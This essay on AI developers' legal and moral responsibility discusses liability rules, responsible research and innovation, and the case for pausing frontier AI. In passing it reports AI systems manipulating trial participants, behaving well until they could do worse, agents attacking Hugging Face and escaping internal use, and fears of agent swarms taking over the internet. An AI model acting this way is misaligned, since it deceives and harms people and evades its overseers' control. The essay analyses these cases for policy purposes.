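No liability rule could be enforced after human extinction, because no claimants, courts or companies would be left. Insurers would never have to pay a claim for extinction either, so they have no financial reason to charge developers for that risk. Even a catastrophe that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible policy, so liability gives the developer no additional financial reason to prevent a deadlier one.

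Weil's solution is to collect the money earlier, after "nearly catastrophic" disasters (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has deceived people in a way neither its maker nor its user wanted, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. Weil would make the company pay for both the injuries and the catastrophe it risked.

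Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident that a court can compensate and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss from extinction is

$80 quadrillion ÷ 10,000 = $8 trillion.

The company has only a 1 in 10 chance of ever facing the lawsuit. For its expected payment to equal the expected loss, the court would have to award

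$8 trillion ÷ 0.1 = $80 trillion.

That is forty times the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic could reach in a share sale, and no firm could pay it. A company worth $2 trillion would in effect face an expected charge of $200 billion, a fortieth of the risk it had created.

Weil's own rule of thumb gives the same result. He says that if there are 1,000 such "warning shots" for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. The example has that ratio, so the largest insurable sum would have to be $80 trillion to cover a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the largest insurable sum were $2 trillion, the method would cover a catastrophe that killed 200 million people. It could cover extinction only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 400,000.

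Weil would also adjust the award according to how closely the accident and the catastrophe are connected. Otherwise a developer could eliminate small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the company in the example cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 100 but left the chance of extinction unchanged, the correct award would rise to $800 trillion. But the company's maximum expected payment would fall to $20 billion, so it would profit from making its model look safer than it was.

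The law would have to change as well. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that there is no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the accident did $100 million of damage, an award of $80 trillion would be 800,000 times the compensation. A defender could say that this limit applies to punishment, whereas Weil wants to put a price on risk, but a court might not accept the distinction.

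The proposal still has some use despite these problems, because a company that might lose everything over a smaller accident has a strong reason to prevent one. But it depends on warning shots being common. If they are rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before a company releases a model, as with new drugs.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis of developers' liability. His strongest objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot earns its developer $10 million a year, gives the public another $100 million in benefits that nobody pays for, and does $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society gains $90 million a year, but a strictly liable developer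 would lose $10 million and shut the service down.

Weil wants governments to subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a developer wants its model to answer particular questions. If the company has to pay whenever someone uses information about medicine doses to harm himself, it will want the model to refuse such questions, however large the subsidy. He is right, but his objection is much weaker when a model breaks into a stranger's network unasked, because nobody benefits from that behaviour, even if the model is useful in other ways.

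He also thinks strict liability would punish developers for too many wrongs that other people commit. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a digital wallet, or a university might carelessly adapt a sound model and produce one that misdiagnoses patients. Hardly anyone would think the original developer should automatically pay in either case. General-purpose models have so many uses that a developer could not foresee or insure against every misuse.

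Lawmakers could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can define these clearly. A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that can find flaws in complicated software is, or one that can find flaws in simple software. He thinks people can draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, which courts do openly in negligence cases. However, California and New York have drawn a usable line by defining catastrophic risk in their safety laws.

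In a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because there is no precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows to be too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying it could not have prevented its model's behaviour. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

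Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about what courts can do. But under a negligence rule, people injured by a model get nothing if releasing it was reasonable on balance, even though others enjoy the benefits. Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between the injurer and the injured, partly because he thinks preventing enormous harms may matter more. So he has not answered Keating's argument that whoever profits from a risk should pay for the injuries it causes.

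### Proof, bankruptcy and ignorance

When nobody understands how a model works, it may be difficult to prove that a developer's *carelessness*, such as skipping a test, caused an injury. Weil thinks this is another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax this requirement when a defendant has plainly been careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't search for a missing sailor who had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the shipowner pay. Under strict liability, a victim would still have to prove that the model contributed to her injury, and judges might have less reason to be lenient about that if she didn't have to prove carelessness.

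Ramakrishnan further argues that a negligence rule gives companies a stronger reason than strict liability does to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, because a careful company can escape liability altogether. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that might do $200 billion of damage, and three possible levels of precaution.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Expected loss to a liable company |
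|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic ones, which would cost it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced ones and $205 million for the comprehensive ones. A negligence rule leads to a better result if courts require only the advanced precautions, because the company can then spend $50 million on them and owe no damages. But if courts require the comprehensive precautions, which cost $200 million, the company will still choose the basic ones. The comprehensive precautions would become its cheapest choice only if it had more than $30 billion to lose, compared with $37.5 billion under strict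 liability. On these figures, negligence has a fairly small advantage over strict liability.

Liability of any kind can also discourage companies from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model and finds a flaw has created evidence that victims can use against it, and it may owe punitive damages because it knew of the flaw. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this problem worse in one respect, because it gives companies a reason to publish a model's weights, which is a riskier form of release. A company that publishes the weights has no records of how people use the model, so victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which model the attacker used. Companies have the same reason to publish under a negligence rule, but a court can then treat that choice as careless.

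He suggests making companies pay extra damages if they fail to investigate or disclose the harm they do. He would also consider making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they never hired independent investigators. But he doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, but he has changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. He wants the law to make developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

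### When a model malfunctions

Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims should not have to find proof of carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, or confirms a psychotic man's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him, its behaviour is strong evidence that something went wrong at the company. Under his proposed *behavioural malfunction doctrine*, a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts might define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that violates people's clear expectations of safety.

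English and American courts have long reasoned in this way about accidents that seldom happen without negligence. In an 1863 case, a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window did not have to explain how it had happened. The doctrine would be particularly useful against AI companies, because most of the experts who could explain a model's behaviour to a jury work for developers or depend on them for access.

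Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, which leaves another gap. If a careless company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may be unable to recover her losses from anyone. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that behave like criminals, partly because developers have made voluntary promises to governments and partly because they created the agent and its tendency to do wrong. Promising and creating a danger are two of the usual grounds for special obligations, and he uses them to extend the ordinary duty of care.

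If courts adopted the stronger version of his doctrine, strict liability would mainly affect developers that could prove they had been careful. The case for it is strongest when such a developer's agent injures a stranger without anyone having told it to. The stranger did nothing to cause the injury, nobody chose to harm her, and the company chose to run the agent. Ramakrishnan is open to a form of strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. But product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not help people hurt by an agent that escaped during internal use. A statute could protect them without making developers pay for every crime their customers commit.

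### Ball's objection

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, is more sceptical of expanding liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he compares advocates of expansion to earlier reformers of American tort law. He grants that they "have a point" in hoping that liability would make companies compete to be safe. But he objects that judges and juries would end up making policy for a general-purpose technology one lawsuit at a time, with results nobody could predict. He has proposed that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, should certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

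Unpredictability is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability, because a strictly liable company knows that taking care won't excuse it, though it still can't predict what a jury will award. Certification might also encourage tests that companies would otherwise avoid, but it would leave victims of misuse to sue a criminal who probably couldn't pay, and to depend on a certifier that competes for developers' business.

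Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, which he thought would leave a "regulatory vacuum". He was answering the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who believed AI's norms were too new for courts to rely on tort law. But courts can't put off a case until an industry has settled its norms, and if they refuse to hear it, the victim bears the loss.

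### The law in December 2026

American courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and held that a chatbot could be a product under product liability law. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other families have sued OpenAI over suicides and a killing. In one case, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, allege that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. When Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026, no state court had clearly decided whether software in general is a product.

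Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a company can still argue that it took reasonable care. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under rules based on product liability.

State legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) called the bill an important first step but wanted the makers of frontier models to be strictly liable. California's governor vetoed the bill. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which did not pass, came closer to Weil's view. It would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model if the model did something that would be a civil wrong or a crime if a human did it. This is roughly the narrow rule that would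 cover a stranger injured by an escaped agent. California's SB 813, introduced the same year, would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, much as Ball proposed. In Illinois, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, proposed to protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The Illinois proposal is hard to defend because recklessness is difficult to prove and a company would get the most protection for the harm that victims are least able to bear. Congress protected the nuclear industry in 1957 by capping American operators' liability, but it also set up a system for compensating victims. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would weaken developers' reasons to prevent the worst accidents.

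The European Union has gone further than the United States in making software companies pay without proof of fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. But a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, a rule similar to Ramakrishnan's doctrine. It may also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

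The revised directive still leaves out the cases that worry Weil and Henson most. In most countries a company can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive does not cover a model that a company has never put on the market, so a person hurt by an escaped internal agent would usually have to prove fault under national law.

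## What has responsible research and innovation achieved?

*Responsible research and innovation* (RRI) is a policy framework meant to get scientists, companies, funders and the public to share the work of thinking about a technology's effects while it is still being developed, and to change course if they dislike what they foresee. Liability rules, by contrast, deal with a dangerous technology mainly after it has hurt someone. In Hart's terms, RRI shifts attention from liability responsibility to role responsibility.

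*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes the British technology scholar David Collingridge on a well-known difficulty with acting early: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. RRI's supporters hoped that a wide range of people, looking at a technology early, would notice problems its inventors had missed.

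European arguments about food did much to shape responsible research and innovation (RRI). Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten recount in *An unfinished journey?* (2021) how mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and the fight over genetically modified crops had damaged public trust in science. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted people to accept new technologies, and some of those involved also thought that citizens had a right to a say. In May 2011 the Commission held a workshop on RRI in Brussels. Few delegates had heard of RRI, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it.

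### Three versions of one idea

The best-known academic account, "Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation" (2013) by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, gives responsible innovation four dimensions. Suppose a laboratory is working on a new pesticide. *Anticipation* means asking what might happen if farmers use it, including unintended effects such as the death of bees. *Reflexivity* means that the scientists examine their own assumptions, for instance that farmers need a stronger pesticide. *Inclusion* means hearing from beekeepers and farm workers early enough for their views to affect the design. *Responsiveness* means changing or dropping the product because of what the laboratory has learned.

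René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked at the Commission, had proposed a different definition in 2011. He described RRI as a transparent process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other". His definition also sets a standard for results, since it aims to make both the innovation process and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

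The Commission adopted six topics, which it called keys: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics and governance. Owen and colleagues say it chose this odd mix because the keys matched lines of work in an existing programme, so officials could continue that work under a new name. The Commission later dropped governance as too hard to implement. It had chosen "improved business as usual" from four options that ranged from no change to a legally binding scheme.

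Gender equality and open access are good aims, but a laboratory could do well on both while building something extremely dangerous. Open access can even increase the danger if the results would help someone make a weapon.

### The balloon that never flew

The most famous trial of the four dimensions was in Britain. In 2010 British research councils funded SPICE, a project on whether particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work was in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump roughly 150 litres of water up a hose to it, to learn how such equipment would behave in the wind.

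The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council would not let the test go ahead until an independent panel had reviewed it. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied that the team had dealt with the safety risks and that the test complied with regulations. It asked for more work on explaining the test's purpose clearly, considering how people might eventually use the technology, and setting up a way to find out what the public thought. In September the council postponed the test, while environmental groups campaigned against it. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people involved had made before the project began.

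SPICE is good evidence that an outside review can delay an experiment for reasons other than safety, but it does little to show that RRI prevents harm, because spraying a few bathfuls of water over Norfolk would have hurt nobody. The panel did not order the cancellation, and the patent might have caused trouble even without a review. The panel's questions mattered because the research council could refuse to let the test proceed. No funder has similar power over a frontier developer, whose investors mostly want it to go faster.

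### Nanotechnology and synthetic biology

The Commission had already tried a code of conduct for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The code, which it recommended to member states in 2008, was voluntary but strict in places. It said researchers should avoid putting nanoparticles into food, toys or cosmetics until somebody had studied the long-term safety of doing so. It also said researchers and their organisations "should remain accountable" for the effects their work might have on present and future generations. Owen and colleagues call this principle contested, which is understandable, because even a chemist who takes care in her own laboratory can hardly answer for everything other people do with her results over the next century.

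The Commission consulted on revising the code but does not seem to have issued a new version. Manufacturers went on putting nanoparticles into cosmetics. Their conduct changed because of ordinary legislation, which since 2013 has required them to label these ingredients and to notify the Commission before selling many of the products that contain them.

Synthetic biology, which designs new biological parts and organisms, brought social scientists into the laboratory. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation funded a large research centre where the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led a group meant to work alongside the biologists. He gave up the role after a few years and complained that the scientists had taken little interest. Britain's official plan for the field, published in 2012, made RRI one of its five themes, and the research councils expected the centres they funded to take it up.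 This gave many young biologists some practice in discussing the effects of their work, but it is harder to point to a product that anyone designed differently as a result.

The field's most concrete safeguard came from outside responsible research and innovation (RRI). In 2009 several companies that make DNA to order agreed to check their customers and screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. They were worried about bioterrorism, and would probably have done the same without RRI.

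### Horizon 2020

The largest experiment with RRI was Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The Commission declared RRI a theme for the whole programme and set aside €462 million for a dedicated part called Science with and for Society, which paid for some 150 RRI projects. The European Research Council, which funds basic science, received about 28 times as much from Horizon 2020, €13 billion.

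The NewHoRRIzon project examined how far the theme had spread. Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) drew on its work in *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, which used policy documents and 112 interviews to study eight of the programme's 19 parts. They found that most of the eight had no meaningful or systematic RRI. The European Research Council did not use the term in its documents. One interviewee saw RRI as an unnecessary burden that took up space in applications that scientists could use to show how excellent their research was. Others said that basic research carried no such obligation to society, much as Percy Bridgman had in 1947.

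The scheme that pays for researchers' training and mobility did better in some respects. Its documents mentioned RRI, and more than 40 per cent of the researchers it supported were women. Tabarés and colleagues think its emphasis on gender equality may have helped. But the scheme told the experts who scored applications not to look at ethical issues, because a separate board dealt with those. One of these experts reported not having been properly informed about the board. Applicants tended to treat ethics as boxes to fill in.

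Companies were harder to reach. *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* (Peter, Maier and colleagues, 2018) summarises the Commission's MoRRI study, which looked at about 2,700 manufacturing firms in six European countries. Roughly 15 per cent considered social and environmental effects when they assessed their own performance, and about 6 per cent had obtained certificates such as the EU Ecolabel. Fewer than one in ten did more than one of the things the study counted as responsible innovation. Most of these firms had probably never heard of RRI, so the figures measure ordinary good practice more than the policy's influence.

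By the time the results were in, the Commission had shifted its attention away from RRI. A new research commissioner preferred Open Science, an agenda that encourages researchers to share data and results early. Horizon Europe, the programme that began in 2021, still lists RRI among its objectives, but Owen and colleagues say RRI is far less visible there, and the programme no longer has a part dedicated to it.

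### Impact statements at an AI conference

AI researchers made their own attempt at anticipation in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad effects on society. Reviewers could reject a paper on ethical grounds, but not solely because of its statement. The organisers reported that most submissions had a section of about 100 words and that about 9 per cent had none.

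Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of these statements and sorted their contents. The most common theme was efficiency, a mostly technical virtue, which appeared in 30 per cent of them. Bias came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, and effects on jobs and on the media, such as fake news, in 6 per cent each. Some authors listed only benefits. About 9 per cent suggested that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. Only 10 per cent mentioned when the effects might arrive, usually just whether they were immediate or distant.

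The authors were also reluctant to take responsibility themselves. Only 24 per cent of the statements indicated who should address the risks, often practitioners, companies or policymakers but sometimes researchers. Boyarskaya and colleagues, who read 35 papers before the conference, noticed the same reluctance. They quote a warning that "some engineers" might deliberately misuse the algorithm. They found that other authors treated the statement as a sales pitch, or claimed that a paper's benefits outweighed its risks without comparing the two. They also praised some authors for admitting uncertainty and giving examples of failure.

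Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that such statements could make researchers less negligent and less reckless, as Douglas defines those terms. It is plausible that they reduce negligence, since someone who has to list the dangers is less likely to overlook them. It is doubtful that they reduce recklessness, which involves knowing about a danger, because a researcher who describes a serious danger and then publishes anyway has shown that she knew. The statement makes her less reckless only if she also does something about the danger, and most researchers seem to have written theirs after finishing the research. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers, the majority had spent less than two hours on their statement.

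In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors state whether they have discussed the possible harms of their work. They may answer "no" or "not applicable" if they give a reason. The checklist now also includes a question about safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse. That question is more specific than anything in the 2020 instructions, but it covers only what researchers choose to publish at the conference, and frontier developers now keep many of their methods secret.

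OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the large language model from which ChatGPT was later developed, included one of the longest statements of 2020. After publishing it, OpenAI built larger models, though the statement had discussed misinformation, fraud, bias and energy use in some detail and called for more research on them.

### Frontier developers and the four dimensions

Frontier developers rarely use the language of RRI, but much of what they did in 2025 and 2026 fits its headings. They are strongest on anticipation, which is the purpose of their capability tests and safety frameworks. Their foresight still has gaps, as the attack on Hugging Face and the low scores for their safety frameworks show.

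The record on responsiveness is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 mainly because their own systems misbehaved, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Anthropic had already dropped its general pledge to pause.

On reflexivity, the companies are selectively frank. Anthropic has published its own lapses in following its safety policy, which few firms do. But the assumption that most needs examining is that a careful company makes the world safer by joining the race to build frontier AI. Every developer's business depends on that assumption, so there is good reason for outsiders to examine it.

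Inclusion is the weakest of the four. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world how its models should behave, and changed some of its guidance in response. This was a real attempt at inclusion, but it covered what a chatbot should say and left out whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Developers also invite outsiders to test their models, but these are experts, and the companies usually choose them. Some of the work is secret and hazardous, and developers cannot publish the details of a weakness. They could still ask the public what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or for what benefits, without revealing any secrets.

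### The critics and their answers

RRI's founders concede that it is vague. Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, wrote that the concept had no agreed definition, and Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, say that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity". Its defenders reply that a broad idea can suit many fields, and that RRI is useful as a place to argue about what innovation is for. That reply is fair if RRI is a topic of debate but weaker if it is a duty, because a company can't tell whether it has met a duty that nobody has defined. The vagueness also allowed the Commission to fill the concept with whatever it was already doing.

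A more serious problem for AI is that RRI mostly reached government-funded research, while businesses account for around two-thirds of research spending, according to Peter and colleagues. The philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens argued in 2015 that companies have good reason to avoid the openness RRI demands, because they often make money from knowing something their competitors do not. Defenders can point to MoRRI's finding that manufacturers with responsible practices launched new products successfully more often and were no less productive. But Peter and colleagues attribute the firms' higher productivity mainly to structural differences between them and other firms. Profitable companies may also have more money to spend on being responsible.

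Critics also say that RRI seldom permits the answer "do not build this". Von Schomberg's definition supports this criticism, since it refers to the "proper embedding" of scientific and technological advances in society, which seems to assume that they will arrive. RRI's defenders can cite SPICE and the nanotechnology code's advice to keep nanoparticles out of food until they had been shown to be safe. They can also cite the biologists who in December 2024 called on their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of these biologists had been working towards such organisms and stopped. These examples show that anticipation can lead to a decision not to build something. But the mirror-life scientists did not need an RRI programme to act as they did, much like the biologists before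 Asilomar, and none of the Commission's keys covered whether a project should exist.

The last complaint is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody has to answer for it. In a declaration issued in Rome in 2014, delegates to a Commission conference called on all stakeholders to "take shared responsibility for the processes and outcomes of research and innovation". Deliberately spreading responsibility this widely risks creating the problem of many hands. If a model kills people after its developer has consulted ethicists, customers and local residents, the developer could say that everyone it consulted had shared in the decision.

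A defender can reply that people often share a duty without losing track of who failed. Sailors take turns keeping watch, and everyone knows whose watch it was when the ship struck a rock, because the captain assigned the watches in advance. SPICE had a roughly similar division of responsibility, in which a named panel asked written questions and a council could say no. RRI usually lacked such a division elsewhere. The nanotechnology code did assign accountability, but it held researchers and their organisations accountable for consequences that many of them could not control, and that principle proved contentious. A workable version for AI would keep the early consultation, give one identifiable party the power to refuse, and leave the developer liable whatever the consultation concluded.

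### Has it reduced harm?

There is no good evidence that RRI has made any technology less harmful. Most of the evidence concerns what researchers believe. MoRRI asked researchers with and without EU funding whether they had noticed various benefits from activities such as public engagement and open access. About a third of the EU-funded group reported that the quality or relevance of their results had improved. Only 12 per cent of that group and 6 per cent of the others reported a changed approach to risk, the benefit most closely related to reducing harm. These figures may be too high, because only 14 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second responded, and people who like RRI were probably more willing to do so. Peter and colleagues themselves recommend that future studies trace benefits to particular activities instead of relying on perceptions.

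MoRRI's most encouraging case is a fisheries project spanning 11 countries, which had little to do with new technology. Researchers involved fishermen in planning studies and collecting data. Together they developed a winter ban on shrimp fishing, which cost the fishermen money at first but, according to the study, helped to secure a sustainable catch. This is roughly how RRI is supposed to work, with people who stand to lose from a restriction helping to design it.

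In another line of work, social scientists and philosophers spent about twelve weeks at a time in laboratories, regularly asking the scientists why they were making particular choices. Erik Fisher, who developed the method, and his colleagues reported that some scientists changed their experiments or safety practices as a result. This is better evidence than a survey, because it records what people did. But the observers were reporting on their own project, and they did not measure whether anybody was safer.

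A convincing study would compare similar projects with and without an RRI process, and ideally the funder would choose at random which projects used one. Independent assessors would record which hazards each team found, what it changed and what went wrong later. They would have to count more frequent events, such as near misses and dangerous designs that a team abandoned, because serious accidents are too rare to show an effect on their own. If one project in a thousand caused a serious accident and RRI halved that rate, 150 projects would produce on average 0.15 accidents without RRI and 0.075 with it, a difference too small to detect.

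Investigators can also test a safeguard directly. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 of them filled the orders. The industry's screening had failed badly, but the suppliers learned exactly what to fix. No evaluation of Horizon 2020 produced anything comparable. Frontier developers could produce such evidence more easily than most industries because they already test their models before release. If they reported each serious hazard they found, what they changed and whether the change survived an outsider's attempt to defeat it, others could judge whether anticipating hazards was making their models safer.

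## Must a developer who accepts these duties stop building?

A developer that finds and fixes every hazard in its models may still be wrong to build them. A creator's duties could range from giving a warning, which is almost no burden, to giving up the work, and different grounds support different duties.

| Duty | What it asks of a frontier developer | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Tell officials and the people at risk what it knows | Ability; danger created |
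| Test | Look for dangerous capabilities before using or selling a model | Danger created; role |
| Contain | Keep agents and model weights under control | Danger created; role |
| Repair | End any harm under way and pay for the damage | Danger created |
| Fund protection | Pay for safety research and for defences outside the company | Danger created; ability |
| Support binding rules | Back laws that would restrict the company itself | Ability; promises it has withdrawn |
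| Slow down | Delay stronger models until safeguards catch up | Danger created; promise |
| Stop | Train no stronger models | Danger created, if nothing justifies the risk |

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the less demanding duties. It had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). While testing its own defences, it also found and disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

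A developer's role supports duties to test and contain its models, because several laws now require both, but no law or code yet specifies when a developer must refuse the work altogether. Ability doesn't give developers a special duty to stop either, since everyone is able to refrain from training a frontier model. A duty to stop therefore depends mostly on the danger that developers create. It need not mean closing the company, which could still sell and study its existing models.

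### The argument for staying at the frontier

Developers that fear a catastrophe tend to accept some version of every duty except the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was persuaded because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

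His fullest defence of continuing to build came on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It needs roughly five premises:

1. Others will build very powerful AI even if this company does not.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends largely on the choices of the people who build and govern it.
3. A careful company at the frontier improves those choices, because rivals copy its methods and compete with it for staff and customers, and because it can argue for better laws.
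4. This improvement outweighs the speed that the company adds to the race.
5. People can build such AI safely.

Amodei concludes that Anthropic should keep building, but more slowly. He says the company would stop if it ever came to doubt that building safely was possible.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a simpler argument the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because it speeds up science, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens national security. But they want limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, though people could relax these limits as safeguards improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control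 over its future. OpenAI therefore accepts a duty to stop under some conditions.

Hardly anyone disputes Amodei's second premise. In support of the third, he reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's recollection, and the history of safety frameworks is better evidence. GovAI counts eleven companies that adopted one after Anthropic published the first. But the example did not prevent backsliding, since several of those companies, like Anthropic itself, later weakened what they had said about pausing.

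The fourth premise is weaker. Amodei acknowledges that leading lets a company do more to raise its rivals' standards but "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect. The argument depends on the difference between them, because a careful developer must at least lower the total risk to justify entering the field.

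The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he can find no explanation of why Amodei believes the fifth, or of why Anthropic would notice if it were false. The complaint is fair, because a developer who promises to stop if the danger becomes too great should be able to say how much danger is too much.

Amodei's reason for slowing down now is also in tension with training stronger models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, a company could spend a year or two studying the models it already has. He could plausibly answer that stronger models will fail in new ways that nobody can study in advance, but that is also a reason to fear building them.

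### Managing a danger and creating one

Amodei writes that the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to build it. His opponents can agree, and reply that a good answer about how to build it does not settle whether to build it.

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm used the term "contrary-to-duty imperatives" for duties that apply to someone who has already done what they should not. James Forrester later gave the example that anyone who commits a murder ought to do it gently, which does not mean that gentle murder is allowed. Similarly, a company that has built a dangerous model must test and contain it, but this duty does not show that the company was entitled to build it.

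The comparison assumes that building is already wrong, but much dangerous work, such as surgery, is not wrong. Anyone who opposes building therefore needs a further reason, and the best candidates are that the public has not consented to the risk and that nobody could repair an extinction. These reasons are strong when the risk of killing everyone is 10 per cent and weak when it is one in a billion. So although the duty not to create a danger comes before the duty to manage it, how much the first duty forbids depends on the size of the risk and on what could justify taking it.

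A developer may say that its safety work offsets the danger it adds. This argument could succeed in principle, since the same people bear the risk of extinction whichever company causes it, and all of them might end up safer. But the company would have to show that it could not do the safety work without building the models. Some research needs access to a frontier model, but much of it does not need a new one, and a rich company could pay for it without training anything.

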